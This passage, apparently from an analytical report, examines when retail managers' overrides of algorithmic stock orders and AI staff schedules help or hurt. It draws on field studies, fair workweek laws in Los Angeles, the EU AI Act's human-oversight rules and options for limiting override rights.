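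Both accounts could be partly right, since a manager may anticipate a heatwave well and still make needless changes for products that sell steadily. But the experiment can't show how much the override rights contributed, because it compared stores that had both recommendations and override rights with stores that had neither. The time saved and the better service levels show that the combination worked. Isolating the effect of override rights would require a third group of stores that had to follow the system, and the published abstract describes no such group.

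### Cutting orders after a sell-out

Özdemir and Tenhiälä examined orders for perishable products at an upmarket European supermarket chain, where managers had to worry about waste as well as missed sales. Managers sometimes caused stockouts by ordering too little. They ordered less than the system proposed about 21% of the time when a product had run out in the past week, compared with about 15% when it had not.

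This is odd, because a sell-out would seem to be a reason to order more. Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute it to censorship bias, the habit of treating recorded sales as total demand. If strawberries sell out after 40 sales, a good ordering system allows for the customers who came too late, but the manager sees only the 40 on the sales report. If the system then orders 70, that looks excessive to her, so she cuts the order and the strawberries soon sell out again.

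The researchers separated this from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a familiar number, here the size of past orders. Anchoring better predicted when managers would cut an order, but cuts after a recent sell-out did more to raise the chance of another sell-out. These estimates come from ordinary trading rather than an experiment, so something else may have prompted some of the cuts, such as a poor delivery or a product nearing the end of its season.

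The figures also complicate the claim that managers over-order fresh food for fear of empty shelves. When a product had not recently sold out, managers at this chain cut 1,370 proposed orders and increased only 568. They may have been more afraid of waste, or the system may have proposed generous orders to begin with. A retailer that assumed its managers always order too much could miss cases where they order too little.

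Using additional data, Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated a rule that blocked managers' cuts after a recent sell-out. It reduced the sell-outs that managers had caused, with only a small increase in the cost of holding stock. The rule is attractive because the system already records when a product runs out, so nobody has to guess the manager's reasons. But it would also block cuts made for good reason, such as when strawberries sell out on Saturday and the manager learns on Monday that the council is closing the road.

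## What overrides do to staff schedules and store productivity

A manager's change to a staff schedule is harder to judge than a change to a stock order, and there is less research on it. A supermarket's stock system records when the strawberries run out, but its tills record only completed sales, so they miss the customers who leave because too few cashiers are working and the queue is long.

### A grocery chain where managers can change both numbers

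The most relevant study, by Kwon and colleagues, covers a grocery chain whose managers can override both an AI tool's demand forecasts and its labour schedules. In his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes the study as examining how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. The researchers therefore treat overrides as a possible source of productivity, not only of mistakes. But "can increase" doesn't mean that overrides usually do, and Kwon's abstract gives neither the size of the gain nor the conditions for it. His description gives retailers a reason to take managers' changes seriously, but they can't use it to predict what their own managers would achieve.

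The study is still a working paper. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo circulated it in December 2022 as *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* lists its 2026 title as *Human-algorithm interactions in labor scheduling decisions*. The new title drops demand forecasting, so the researchers may now concentrate on changes to the schedule.

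The dissertation's other two chapters pull in different directions. In one, on scheduling laws, Kwon and Raman discuss flexible schedules as a possible key driver of store productivity. In the other, they study how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. A manager who keeps moving shifts to follow the customers may therefore get a better schedule on paper and a worse one in the shop. Suppose Saturday's plan needs three cashiers. If each has a 95% chance of turning up on time, all three will do so on 86% of Saturdays. If irregular hours reduce each cashier's chance to 90%, the figure falls to 73%. (These percentages are invented, and they assume that one cashier's lateness has nothing to do with another's.)

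### How often managers change schedules

Two companies have published high override rates for staff scheduling, but neither names the study behind its figure. C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, an analytics company's account of its own webinar, puts the rate at 66%. The two speakers were a C5i executive and Ananth Raman, who is Kwon's co-author and an adviser to C5i. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post from a scheduling-software vendor, reports that managers overrode 84% of 99 million AI-generated shifts, and attributes the figure to an unnamed "Harvard Business write-up".

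Neither figure is a safe benchmark without the original research. C5i's account also contains at least one number that can't be right. C5i describes a dataset of more than a trillion shifts from major retailers, and puts American retail employment at over 14 million people. That would be about 71,000 shifts for each of those workers, or more than 250 years of full-time work.

Even a properly sourced override rate would need careful reading, because one problem can change several shifts. Suppose the program gives Ben a Saturday shift he can't work. The manager gives that shift to Chloe, Chloe's Sunday shift to Dev, and Dev's Monday shift to Ben. She has overridden 10% of a 30-shift weekly schedule because of one wrong record, and the shop still has the same number of people working at every hour.

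Counting only edited shifts can also miss important changes. If a manager raises the forecast for a bank holiday weekend, the scheduling program may add a dozen shifts that she never edits, and the firm would record no overrides.

A low override rate doesn't show that people agree with the software. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers and managers described workplace AI systems that made compliance the default and deviation difficult, with managers' oversight adding to the pressure. Some of the difficulty has a real basis, since managers saw how one person's departure from the plan disrupted other people's work, while workers tended to judge the output by their own immediate tasks. These personal accounts can't show how common the pressure is, but a retailer that sees few objections should at least find out how hard it is to object.

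### Wrong availability is a different problem from a wrong forecast

An inaccurate input, such as an outdated availability record, can lead to a bad schedule even when the demand forecast is right. Suppose Ben has started a college course and can no longer work on Tuesdays, but his record hasn't changed. The program could forecast Tuesday's customers perfectly and still leave a gap at the tills. Kwon, Moreno and Raman (2025) study inaccurate inputs in their own right in *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, a working paper with evidence from algorithmic labour scheduling.

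At two minutes per customer, a cashier can serve 30 customers an hour. If the program schedules three cashiers for an hour with 90 customers and Ben doesn't turn up, the other two can serve only 60. A manager who finds a replacement restores the planned capacity without changing the forecast. The earlier formula for forecast accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of this change, because her adjustment *a* is zero.

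If a manager thinks the scheduling program has given Ben a Tuesday shift he can't work, she can check by asking him beforehand. When she disputes a demand forecast, she has to wait to see how many customers come, and one busy Tuesday won't prove much. If she corrects Ben's record, the program will leave him off every later Tuesday, whereas if she only edits the shift, she will have to do it again next week. Better forecasting software won't prevent this mistake, because the forecast didn't cause it.

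Retailers will find it hard to keep these records up to date because their staff change quickly. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, studied 280 million shifts at 20 large American retail chains, which kept an average of 52% of their employees from one year to the next. At that rate, a store with 50 employees has to replace about 24 people a year and enter the hours and skills of each new employee. A manager quoted in Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* said that after hiring someone, she had to rework the schedule around that person's availability.

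Some of what a manager knows about her staff is hard to record in a database. Gallino and Apaolaza argue that only store managers can understand who is juggling childcare, who has a two-hour commute and who thrives on extra shifts. This is private information about the supply of labour, unlike knowledge of a village fête, which is private information about demand. A retailer could record a fixed rule, such as no shifts before nine, but childcare arrangements may change from week to week, and an employee may prefer to tell her manager about them rather than fill in a form.

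Software can also weaken the conversations that supply this information. Participants in *From Tool to Agent* had previously asked managers and colleagues questions and negotiated exceptions with them, and one participant missed those connections after the AI system arrived. If nobody mentions Ben's college course, his manager won't know to correct his record, even if the software makes corrections easy.

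A retailer could therefore reasonably let managers correct employees' availability while keeping tighter control over changes to the forecast. It would need to check that the corrections were genuine, because a manager who thinks the program has scheduled too many people on Tuesday could cut a shift by marking an available employee as unavailable. The retailer would then mistake her disagreement with the forecast for a change in the employee's availability. Asking the employee to confirm the change would prevent this.

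### Schedules with the right number of hours in the wrong places

C5i reports that yearly labour forecasts have an error of less than 1%, while hourly errors can reach 50%. The two figures are compatible, because an hour that is busier than forecast can cancel out one that is quieter. A shop that opens 14 hours a day is open for about 5,100 hours a year. If every hour had a typical error of 50%, and the errors were unrelated and the hours equally busy, the typical error in the yearly total would be

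50% / √5,100 ≈ 0.7%

Real errors are related, since a heatwave, for example, affects every hour of the day, so the calculation shows only how such a large difference can arise. Because of this difference, a head office can set a sensible annual labour budget and still have little idea how many cashiers a store needs at five o'clock on Saturday. A manager might improve the schedule without adding hours by moving a shift from Tuesday morning to Saturday afternoon.

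Even with a perfect forecast, a scheduling program may not find the best schedule. *A Mixed-Integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (2024) describes a program tested on three weeks of planning for a medium-to-large store. It had an hour to run, compared with around six hours for a manager working by hand. For one of the weeks, its best schedule had a penalty score of 87,691, where lower is better. The program could prove only that no schedule would score below 23,073, so the best possible schedule might have been barely better than the one it found or might have had about a quarter of the penalty.

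That leaves a manager some room to improve on the program, although she may break rules to do it. The optimiser kept to all of its constraints, which managers often violate in practice. Some violations are probably mistakes and others sensible exceptions, such as giving an employee a long day she asked for so that she can have Friday off.

The supermarket study also found that a manager's schedule can look worse than it is, because managers sometimes schedule an employee for a single task and then let that person move freely around the department. A schedule that is one cashier short, for example, may not cause trouble if the person filling the bread shelves opens a till when the queue grows. The researchers therefore measured coverage by department as well as by task.

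Tools that show the effects of a change can help people revise schedules. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025), 28 Terranova employees revised half of the schedules by hand and half with a tool that let them change the inputs, see the effects and choose from suggested improvements. The researchers varied which questions people did by hand, and in what order, so that practice or easier questions wouldn't skew the comparison. Employees worked faster and produced better schedules with the tool. However, the researchers had told them to improve the schedules, so the study doesn't show whether they would know which ones to change.

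### What a short-staffed peak costs

In *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*, Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan analysed hourly data on customer traffic, sales and labour from 41 stores of a large retail chain. They calculated each store's benchmark staffing level using a model that draws on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. All 41 stores were systematically understaffed during a three-hour peak.

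Queueing theory shows why a schedule based on average workload can fail at busy times. At the supermarket's two minutes per customer, three cashiers can serve exactly 90 customers an hour, with no time to spare. If a few customers arrive together or one has a full trolley, a queue forms and no cashier is free to clear it. In the standard queueing model, where customers arrive at random and service times vary, the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the rush lasts. With a fourth cashier, the average wait settles at about one minute.

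A manager who adds a fourth cashier may therefore be right even though the forecast of 90 customers is accurate. She is correcting the step that turns customers into hours of work. If she makes the change by raising the forecast to 120, she gets the staff she needs but records an inaccurate forecast, as the British retailer's planners did when they entered stock targets as forecasts.

Mani and colleagues concluded that removing the shortages could significantly increase sales and profit. In *The retail scheduling paradox*, a blog post for the scheduling-software vendor Quinyx, Siddeeq (2026) adds that the same stores had more staff than their traffic justified at other times of day. She also repeats estimates that ending understaffing could raise sales by 7% and profit by 5.7%. She took those figures from another vendor's summary, so they are better treated as a rough indication than as a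 forecast for any particular store.

Other research on matching staffing to customer traffic offers similar evidence. Rogelio Oliva, a co-author of *Traffic-based Labor Planning in Retail Stores*, told MIT Sloan that stores using his team's staffing rule could achieve 99% of their potential sales, a possible increase of 10%. He also warned that adding staff eventually brings diminishing returns.

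The 41-store study did not examine overrides, so it can't show whether managers caused the shortages or would have fixed them if they could. Every store had the same problem, which suggests a chain-wide cause. Mani and colleagues examined two possible causes, forecasting errors and scheduling constraints. An override lets a manager with better information correct a forecasting error, but it doesn't remove a scheduling constraint.

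Suppose the rush lasts three hours, but a union agreement sets a minimum shift of four. At $20 an hour, an extra cashier costs $80. If the store keeps 30% of sales as profit before wages, she has to bring in at least $267 of extra sales to cover her wages. If she would bring in only $250, the store makes more money without her, even with the queue. A store can therefore be understaffed for its customer traffic and still have the most profitable schedule that its rules allow.

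An earlier draft by the same researchers, also called *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Sales and Profitability in Retail Stores*, instead assumed that managers were trying to maximise profit and worked out what an hour of labour must be costing them. If a manager stops adding cashiers when another hour would still bring in $35 of profit before wages, she is acting as if that hour costs $35, even if the wage is $20. The implied cost varied considerably between stores and over time. The extra $15 might reflect training, or the trouble of finding anyone willing to work on Saturday. It might also reflect a tight labour budget, in which case letting her change the schedule wouldn't help unless she could also spend more.

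### How short staffing makes a low forecast look right

Short staffing hides demand just as an empty shelf does. Suppose 90 customers want to buy something between five and six every Saturday. The program forecasts 90 and recommends three cashiers, but the manager expects 60 and schedules two. They serve 60 customers, and the other 30 give up. Because the store records only 60 sales, the manager's forecast looks exactly right and the program's looks 30 too high.

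The mistake can then spread to the program. Suppose it corrects each forecast by 30% of the last recorded error and rounds to the nearest whole cashier. If the manager keeps cutting the third cashier, this happens:

| Saturday | Program's forecast | Cashiers it recommends | Cashiers on duty | Customers who want to buy | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 81 | 3 | 2 | 90 | 60 |
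| 3 | 75 | 2 | 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 90 | 60 |

By the third Saturday, the program recommends two cashiers by itself. The manager no longer has to override it, so the override rate falls and the program appears to have learned from her. In a real shop, some of the 30 customers would wait or come back on Sunday, and the forecast would fall more slowly.

Retailers can catch some of these cases by marking any hour when every till was busy throughout, just as they would mark a day when the strawberries sold out. A door counter is better because it also counts people who leave without buying. Mani and colleagues had traffic data of this kind. But a door counter still misses people who have learned to avoid the shop on Saturdays.

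Adding a cashier is another way for a manager to check whether the sales records understate demand. If sales rise well above 60 with a third person on duty, the earlier records were too low. Cutting a shift provides no such test, because the store can't serve customers it has no staff for. This is a reason to worry more about repeated cuts than occasional additions, even though planners' cuts did better than their increases in the studies of product forecasts.

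The same feedback can affect a store's whole labour budget. The book chapter *AI for Labor Budgets and Scheduling* describes a "store death spiral". Most retailers base a store's labour budget on its sales, so a bad month leads to fewer hours. With fewer hours, staff can't keep the shelves full, so sales fall again and the next budget shrinks too.

Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how strongly sales respond to staffing. Suppose a 1% cut in hours reduces sales by about 0.4%, and each month's hours are proportional to the previous month's sales. If bad luck lowers sales by 10% for one month, the store loses 10% of its hours the next month. Sales are then about 4% below normal that month and less than 2% below normal the month after, so the store recovers. Sales would fail to recover only if a 1% cut in hours reduced them by at least 1%.

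A lasting loss of trade is more serious. Let *s* be the share of sales that the store would keep if its hours stayed the same, and let *b* be the percentage fall in sales from a 1% cut in hours. Sales and hours then settle at this share of their old level:

*s*^(1 / (1 − *b*))

If a new competitor takes 10% of trade, *s* is 0.9. With *b* at 0.4, the store settles at about 84% of its old sales, so the budget rule turns a 10% loss into one of 16%. That extra loss is large for a rule that looks neutral, though "death spiral" overstates it. The chapter proposes building the budget from the work that needs doing, which would break the link between sales and budget. A manager allowed to add hours above the budget could also break it, provided she knew the store was losing sales for lack of staff.

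### When sales per hour rise and profit falls

Labour productivity usually means sales, or some other output, per hour of work. It is a natural way to judge a schedule, but a manager can raise it with changes that make the store less profitable. Suppose a store earns 30% of its sales as profit before wages and pays $20 an hour.

| | Original schedule | After the manager cuts 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
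| Hours | 100 | 90 |
| Sales | $20,000 | $18,900 |
| Sales per hour | $200 | $210 |
| Profit before wages | $6,000 | $5,670 |
| Wages | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Profit after wages | $4,000 | $3,870 |

The manager raised productivity by 5% but lost the store $130 by cutting ten hours. Those hours brought in $110 of sales each, well below the average of $200, so removing them raised the average. But each hour earned $33 before wages and cost $20 in wages, so the store lost $13 for every hour she cut.

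Sales per hour rises whenever sales fall by a smaller percentage than hours. Profit after wages rises only if

percentage fall in sales < percentage fall in hours × (wages / profit before wages)

In the example, wages are a third of profit before wages, so a 10% cut in hours raises profit only if sales fall by less than 3.3%. Sales fell by 5.5%. When sales fall by between 3.3% and 10%, productivity rises but profit falls, so a retailer that rewards managers for productivity will be rewarding them for a cut that reduces profit.

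This range is probably wide at many retailers. C5i, citing the National Retail Federation, puts labour at roughly 10% to 15% of sales in American retail. If profit before wages is 30% of sales, wages equal between a third and a half of that profit. A 10% cut in hours would lower profit if it reduced sales by more than 3.3% to 5%.

A manager can also raise both productivity and profit. If she keeps all 100 hours but moves some of them from a quiet morning to the Saturday rush, and sales rise to $20,400, productivity becomes $204 an hour and profit $4,120. Higher sales per hour therefore mean higher profit when hours stayed the same or increased, as long as wages are less than profit before wages. When hours fell, a retailer has to calculate profit to know whether it rose. Whether hours fell is therefore the main thing to look for in Kwon and colleagues' results on productivity. A productivity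 gain would strongly support overrides if it came from moving shifts to busier times, but it might count against them if it came from cutting hours.

Productivity can also fall for reasons unrelated to how well a manager schedules. One Gap manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work when given four days' notice that corporate leadership would visit, according to Equitable Growth. If a store normally sells $200,000 of clothes with 1,000 hours of work, another 125 hours with no extra sales would reduce its productivity from $200 to $178 of sales per hour.

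### Separating the override from the manager

Some managers run better stores than others, which makes overrides hard to evaluate. In *Why AI Might Not Make You More Productive*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, the economist Chad Syverson describes a study of two huge retail companies. He and his co-authors measured sales per worker in every store and separated the part due to the store, such as the effect of a good location, from the part due to the manager.

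Retail managers often change stores, which makes it possible to separate a manager's effect on productivity from the store's. If productivity rises when a manager arrives at one store and falls at the one she left, she probably contributed to both changes. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that individual managers have a substantial effect on productivity. But a manager who habitually runs her stores with too few staff could also score well on sales per worker.

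If the managers who override most also have the most productive stores, they may be good at scheduling. Or they may be good at hiring and training, and just confident enough to change the software's schedules. In the second case, a retailer would gain nothing by telling its weaker managers to override more.

Comparing weeks when a manager changed the schedule with weeks when the same manager left it alone avoids that problem, but it mixes the effect of the override with the effect of whatever prompted it. If she adds staff for the week of a fête, sales would have risen that week anyway, and the comparison attributes that rise to her override. If she cuts shifts when roadworks close the road, it also counts the sales lost to the roadworks as an effect of the cut.

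A better test would copy the first car-parts experiment, in which the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in some randomly chosen stores and the software's in others. For schedules, managers would submit their changes as usual, and the retailer would put a random half of them into effect. It would then compare profit after wages between the changes it made and those it didn't, counting any sales that moved to another hour or day. The retailer would have to exclude corrections to availability from the test and always make them, because otherwise it would schedule some employees when they can't work, such as a student who has college on Tuesdays.

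## How overrides affect employees, and which laws apply

The scheduling program gives Chloe, a cashier, a Thursday shift from four until nine. Three weeks ahead, the manager remembers that her child's nursery closes at six and gives her the morning shift instead. On the Wednesday of another week, the manager sees a forecast of heavy rain and cancels Chloe's shift for the next day, after she has booked a babysitter. The system records each change as one edit to one shift, but the first lets Chloe work and the second costs her five hours' pay.

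How an override affects an employee therefore depends on when the manager makes it and whose problem it solves. An override that helps one employee can also hurt another, because if Chloe moves to the morning, somebody else has to work until nine.

Late changes to shifts are common. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) cites surveys of American service workers from 2023 to 2025 in which 63% reported a change to the timing of a shift and 15% reported the cancellation of a whole shift. The surveys don't show how many of these changes began with a manager overriding software.

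### Steadier schedules at Gap

The best evidence on whether steadier schedules cost a retailer money comes from the clothing chain Gap. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022) reports a field experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 19 stores to try five practices and left the other nine as they were:

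- Shifts start and end at the same times on different days.
- Each employee works the same shifts from week to week.
- A core group of part-time staff can expect at least 20 hours a week.
- Stores that look short-staffed at particular times get extra hours for those times.
- Employees can swap shifts through a phone app without involving a manager.

The practices raised sales by 3.3% and reduced labour by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the only direct expense was about $31,200 for extra staffing. That is about $47 per store per week, so the extra staff alone probably don't explain the result. This earlier report also put the rise in median sales at 7%, but the later estimate of a 3.3% average rise is safer to use.

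Employees in the 19 stores turned more visitors into buyers and arrived late less often, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. One manager said that somebody who works every Tuesday already knows which promotion signs to put up. Managers could choose which practices to adopt, so the 5.1% average over all 19 stores includes some that changed little. Adjusting for how fully each store adopted the practices raises the estimate to 16.4%, but 28 stores is a small sample for such a large estimate.

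The experiment tested scheduling practices. It didn't compare managers who could override the software with managers who couldn't. It also didn't test advance notice, because the comparison stores had that too. In October 2015, just before the experiment, Gap told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a store could cancel a few hours before they began.

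Even so, the result suggests that a regular schedule benefits the store, and a program that only matches staff to forecast customers won't account for that benefit. If the program moves Chloe from her usual Thursday to Friday because of a small rise in the forecast, a manager may increase profit by moving her back. But managers may also reduce profit if they keep moving her on hunches. The experiment doesn't show which they do more often.

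Schedules change mostly for reasons other than customer traffic. Williams and colleagues found that changes in traffic explained only 30% of the variation in Gap stores' weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which sent inaccurate information about deliveries, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by executives. If a delivery moves from Tuesday to Wednesday and a store manager moves two shifts with it, she is passing on someone else's late change. If she could not override the schedule, there would be no staff to unpack the delivery.

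### Why employees leave different stores for different reasons

Steady schedules may matter more in some shops than in others. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, Gallino and Apaolaza used data on 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people to find which features of a schedule best predict who will leave. They started with 166 measures of consistency, notice, employees' control, fatigue and fairness. They narrowed these to the best predictors with LASSO regression, a statistical method that discards most of the candidate measures, and ran it separately for different companies, states and groups of workers.

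Retailers that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their staff each month, compared with 7% to 8% at those that gave less than a week. At a steady 5% a month, 54% of the original staff would remain after a year, compared with 37% to 42% at 7% to 8% a month. But of two retailers that gave about 12 days' notice, one lost nearly twice as many people as the other.

The study measures employees' control by how often managers agreed to requests for time off or different hours, which is close to counting helpful overrides. Approval rates ranged from below 50% to nearly 100%. Companies that approved more requests tended to keep staff longer, but the company with the lowest turnover approved only about two-thirds. At two retailers, scheduling had almost no connection with turnover.

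Gallino and Apaolaza conclude that retailers should rely on frontline managers to tailor schedules to each site. Short rests between shifts were the better predictor of employees leaving in high-volume grocery and convenience stores, while unfairness and inconsistency were the better predictor in fashion and cosmetics.

This is a reasonable argument for letting managers change schedules, but the effect of doing so has not been tested here. Retailers that approve more requests may also pay better or hire more carefully, and either could explain why their staff stay. When several measures rise and fall together, LASSO may keep one and drop the others almost arbitrarily, so some of the differences between sites may come from the method. Gallino and Apaolaza know of no organisation that has fully adopted their approach. They also want managers to work from the store's data and to try out changes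 before spreading them, which gives managers less freedom than letting each one schedule as she likes.

### The price of a late change in Los Angeles

Schneider and Harknett count ten fair workweek laws in the United States, nine local and one statewide, in Oregon. All ten require employers to give advance notice of schedules and to pay workers extra, known as predictability pay, for some late changes. The usual notice period is 14 days, although New York City requires only three for retail workers.

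Los Angeles applies its law to retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. The law took effect on 1 April 2023, and fines began that September, according to the city's *Fair Work Week Information*. The *Los Angeles Municipal Code* requires employers to give written notice of the schedule at least 14 calendar days before the work period starts. If the work period is a week beginning on Monday, employees learn about Monday's shifts at least 14 days ahead and Sunday's at least 20.

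After that deadline, employees can decline hours or shifts that weren't in the schedule. If they accept a change that the employer wants, or the employer cuts their hours, these premiums apply:

| Employer's late change | Extra pay | Example at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Move a shift to another date, time or place without reducing its length | One hour's pay for each change | $20 |
| Add more than 15 minutes | One hour's pay, plus normal wages for the added time | A new four-hour shift costs $100 instead of $80 |
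| Cut at least 15 minutes | Half pay for the time not worked | Cancelling a five-hour shift costs $50 |
| Keep someone on call and not use them | Half pay for the time not worked | Four hours on call cost $40 |

Under a separate rest rule, an employee must agree in writing to start a shift less than ten hours after the last one ended, and then earns time and a half for it, no matter how early the employer published the schedule.

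Los Angeles County's *Fair Workweek Ordinance* has required large retailers in the county's unincorporated areas to give employees 14 days' notice of their work schedules since July 2025. The premiums in the county's *Amendments to Title 8* (2025) match those in the City of Los Angeles.

These premiums change which overrides are worth making. Suppose Chloe earns $20 an hour in Los Angeles, and her manager is considering cancelling her five-hour shift tomorrow. Without the law, cancelling would save $100 in wages, so the store would gain if Chloe were likely to bring in less than $100 of profit before wages. With the law, the store would still owe her $50, so it would gain only if she were likely to bring in less than the $50 it saved. Chloe would still lose half her wages, and the premium wouldn't cover the cost of her babysitter.

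Adding staff late also becomes harder to justify. If the store keeps 30% of sales as profit before wages, an extra four-hour shift has to bring in $333 of sales to break even, instead of $267. Because the added hour's pay is fixed, it raises the cost of small changes by the largest proportion. Asking Chloe to stay an extra half-hour costs $30, three times her normal wages for that time.

Input overrides can be expensive in the same way. If a manager raises the forecast after publishing the schedule and the program adds a dozen shifts, she may owe $240 in premiums for changing one number. A retailer could show her that cost before she confirms the change. The premium will have less effect on her choices if head office pays it out of a separate budget.

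Under the law, whether an employer owes predictability pay depends on the reason for a change as well as its timing. The employer owes none when an employee asks for the change, or when an employee agrees to cover for an absent colleague after being told that she may refuse. If Ben calls in sick on Saturday and Chloe volunteers to take his shift, the store pays her only her normal wages. The law also exempts emergencies and extra hours that already earn overtime pay, among other cases.

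### What managers changed after the law

*The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Kwon and Raman, compares workers in Los Angeles with workers elsewhere at the same seven retail chains. All seven used the same AI scheduling tool, and managers could edit its schedules before and after employees saw them. The tool usually produced a schedule three or four weeks ahead, according to the paper's appendix. A manager in Los Angeles therefore has roughly one or two weeks to override it without paying a premium.

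Two weeks' notice is long enough for managers to use some kinds of private information but not others. A manager will usually know about a street fair or a road closure that far ahead, and she can ask employees about childcare in advance, but she won't know about a heatwave. The law therefore makes it expensive to act on information that arrives late, even when that information is good.

Kwon and Raman measured notice from the last time anybody changed a shift. If a manager posts Thursday's shift three weeks ahead and moves it the day before, the shift counts as having one day's notice. The measure therefore includes late overrides as well as late publication. The law increased average notice by 8.6% in one estimate and by 1.31 days in another, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%.

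Managers seem to have given workers more notice by making schedule changes earlier, while making at least as many changes as before. In the appendix's comparison of Los Angeles workers with closely matched workers elsewhere, the estimated gain in notice is about 8.5% before controlling for the number of edits managers made and 9.6% after. If managers had simply stopped overriding the tool, controlling for edits should have made the gain smaller.

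The fair workweek law did not make schedules more consistent. Start times and weekly hours varied as much as before, which makes sense because managers can give an employee different shifts every week without penalty, as long as they publish the schedule on time. The Gap experiment changed the consistency of schedules while all stores had the same notice policy, so its 5.1% gain in productivity is not an estimate of how a fair workweek law would affect a store.

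Kwon and Raman also found no evidence that the law reduced employees' hours, cut hiring or increased turnover. Other studies mostly agree about hours, although Schneider and Harknett describe an Oregon study in which men's employment and hours rose while women's fell. They also cite a study by Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez of five laws, in which the share of workers whose shift times had changed in the past month fell by seven percentage points. Cancellations did not fall significantly, so half pay may be too little to prevent them.

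More than a third of shifts in Los Angeles still had less than 14 days' notice after the law took effect. Some of these late changes were probably requests from employees or cover for absences, others may have been worth the premium, and some may have broken the law. Kwon and Raman couldn't tell who asked for each change or whether stores paid the premiums, and they point out that employers save money by presenting their own changes as voluntary. Workers covered by such laws in Seattle, Chicago and New York still felt pressure to accept managers' requests, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*.

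The Los Angeles results come from only 175 stores in the city, all belonging to large chains with advanced software. The city's minimum wage also rose three months after the law took effect, though an earlier rise had no detectable effect on notice. The study didn't measure sales or profit, so it can't show how many useful late overrides the law prevented. (Some of the retailers' suppliers have paid Kwon for consulting, but the retailers themselves have not.)

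### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who need not be store managers. The high-risk list covers AI that employers use to make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. A program that fills shifts using only forecast demand, availability and legal limits probably falls outside the list, but one that gives the busiest shifts to the fastest cashiers probably falls within it. The boundary is uncertain, because a program that decides how many hours each person gets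 might count as affecting the terms of work. The duties for employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

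## Who may override, how often and on what terms

Scheduling laws restrict some late changes, but a retailer sets most of its own rules on overrides. It can ban overrides, allow them all or allow only some, and each option prevents one kind of mistake but permits another.

### What each rule prevents and permits

Suppose the manager of the village supermarket would make six changes to the program's orders in June if she were free to make any she wanted. The last column shows how each change would affect profit, which nobody could know in advance.

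| Change | Reason | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 more punnets of strawberries | Village fête | +£30 |
| 20 fewer loaves | Road closure | +£12 |
| 8 more sandwiches | Coach party | +£6 |
| 10 more punnets of strawberries | A feeling that trade is picking up | −£8 |
| 12 more yoghurts | Yoghurt sold out last week | −£10 |
| 40 more bags of salad | Fear of a stock audit | −£35 |

The next table applies different rules to these six changes.

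| Rule | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it permits | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Needless changes | Ignoring what the manager knows | £0 |
| Free overrides | Ignoring what she knows | Needless changes of any size | −£5 |
| At most two changes | A long run of needless changes | Spending the two badly, or blocking a good third | +£42 at best |
| Strawberries only | Needless changes to other products | Needless changes to strawberries, and missed events elsewhere | +£22 |
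| Named events only | Changes based on a feeling or a fear | Invented events, or events the forecast already includes | +£48 |
| Approval above 25 units | Large mistakes | Small mistakes, and refusal of good large changes | +£30 if the reviewer is right |
| Duty to report, algorithm decides | Changes of the wrong size | Misjudging events the algorithm has never met | +£36 if it misses only the roadworks |

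The invented figures decide which rule comes out best here, but the weaknesses would appear in any shop.

Banning overrides makes most sense where people rarely have information the algorithm lacks. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes a test at Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, in which algorithms made restocking decisions that human buyers couldn't override. The algorithms did best with slow-moving goods, which left the buyers free to concentrate on top sellers. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) summarises a field experiment by Liu and colleagues, apparently the same one, in which the algorithm beat human buyers on both stockouts and inventory.

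Dividing the work this way limits override rights by product. A retailer can choose the products using last year's margins, and the car-parts merchants earned most of their extra profit on high-margin and new parts. But managers may also have private information about products that aren't on the list. A manager who may change only the strawberry order, for example, can't order more sandwiches when a coach party is due.

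A retailer can limit override rights to named events, such as a local fête, and check afterwards that the event took place. But a manager who wants more salad can probably find an event to justify ordering it.

Requiring approval for overrides above a set size may send the wrong changes to the reviewer. At the four British companies, large changes usually did better than small ones. A regional manager would therefore spend her time on the stronger overrides while the weaker ones went through unread, and she is less likely than the store manager to have heard about local events such as a fête. Managers can also get round the rule by splitting a change, for example by asking for 40 more bags of salad as 25 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. Approval does stop someone from ordering 600 punnets by typing an extra zero, but a very high threshold is enough for that.

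### Reporting information without changing the order

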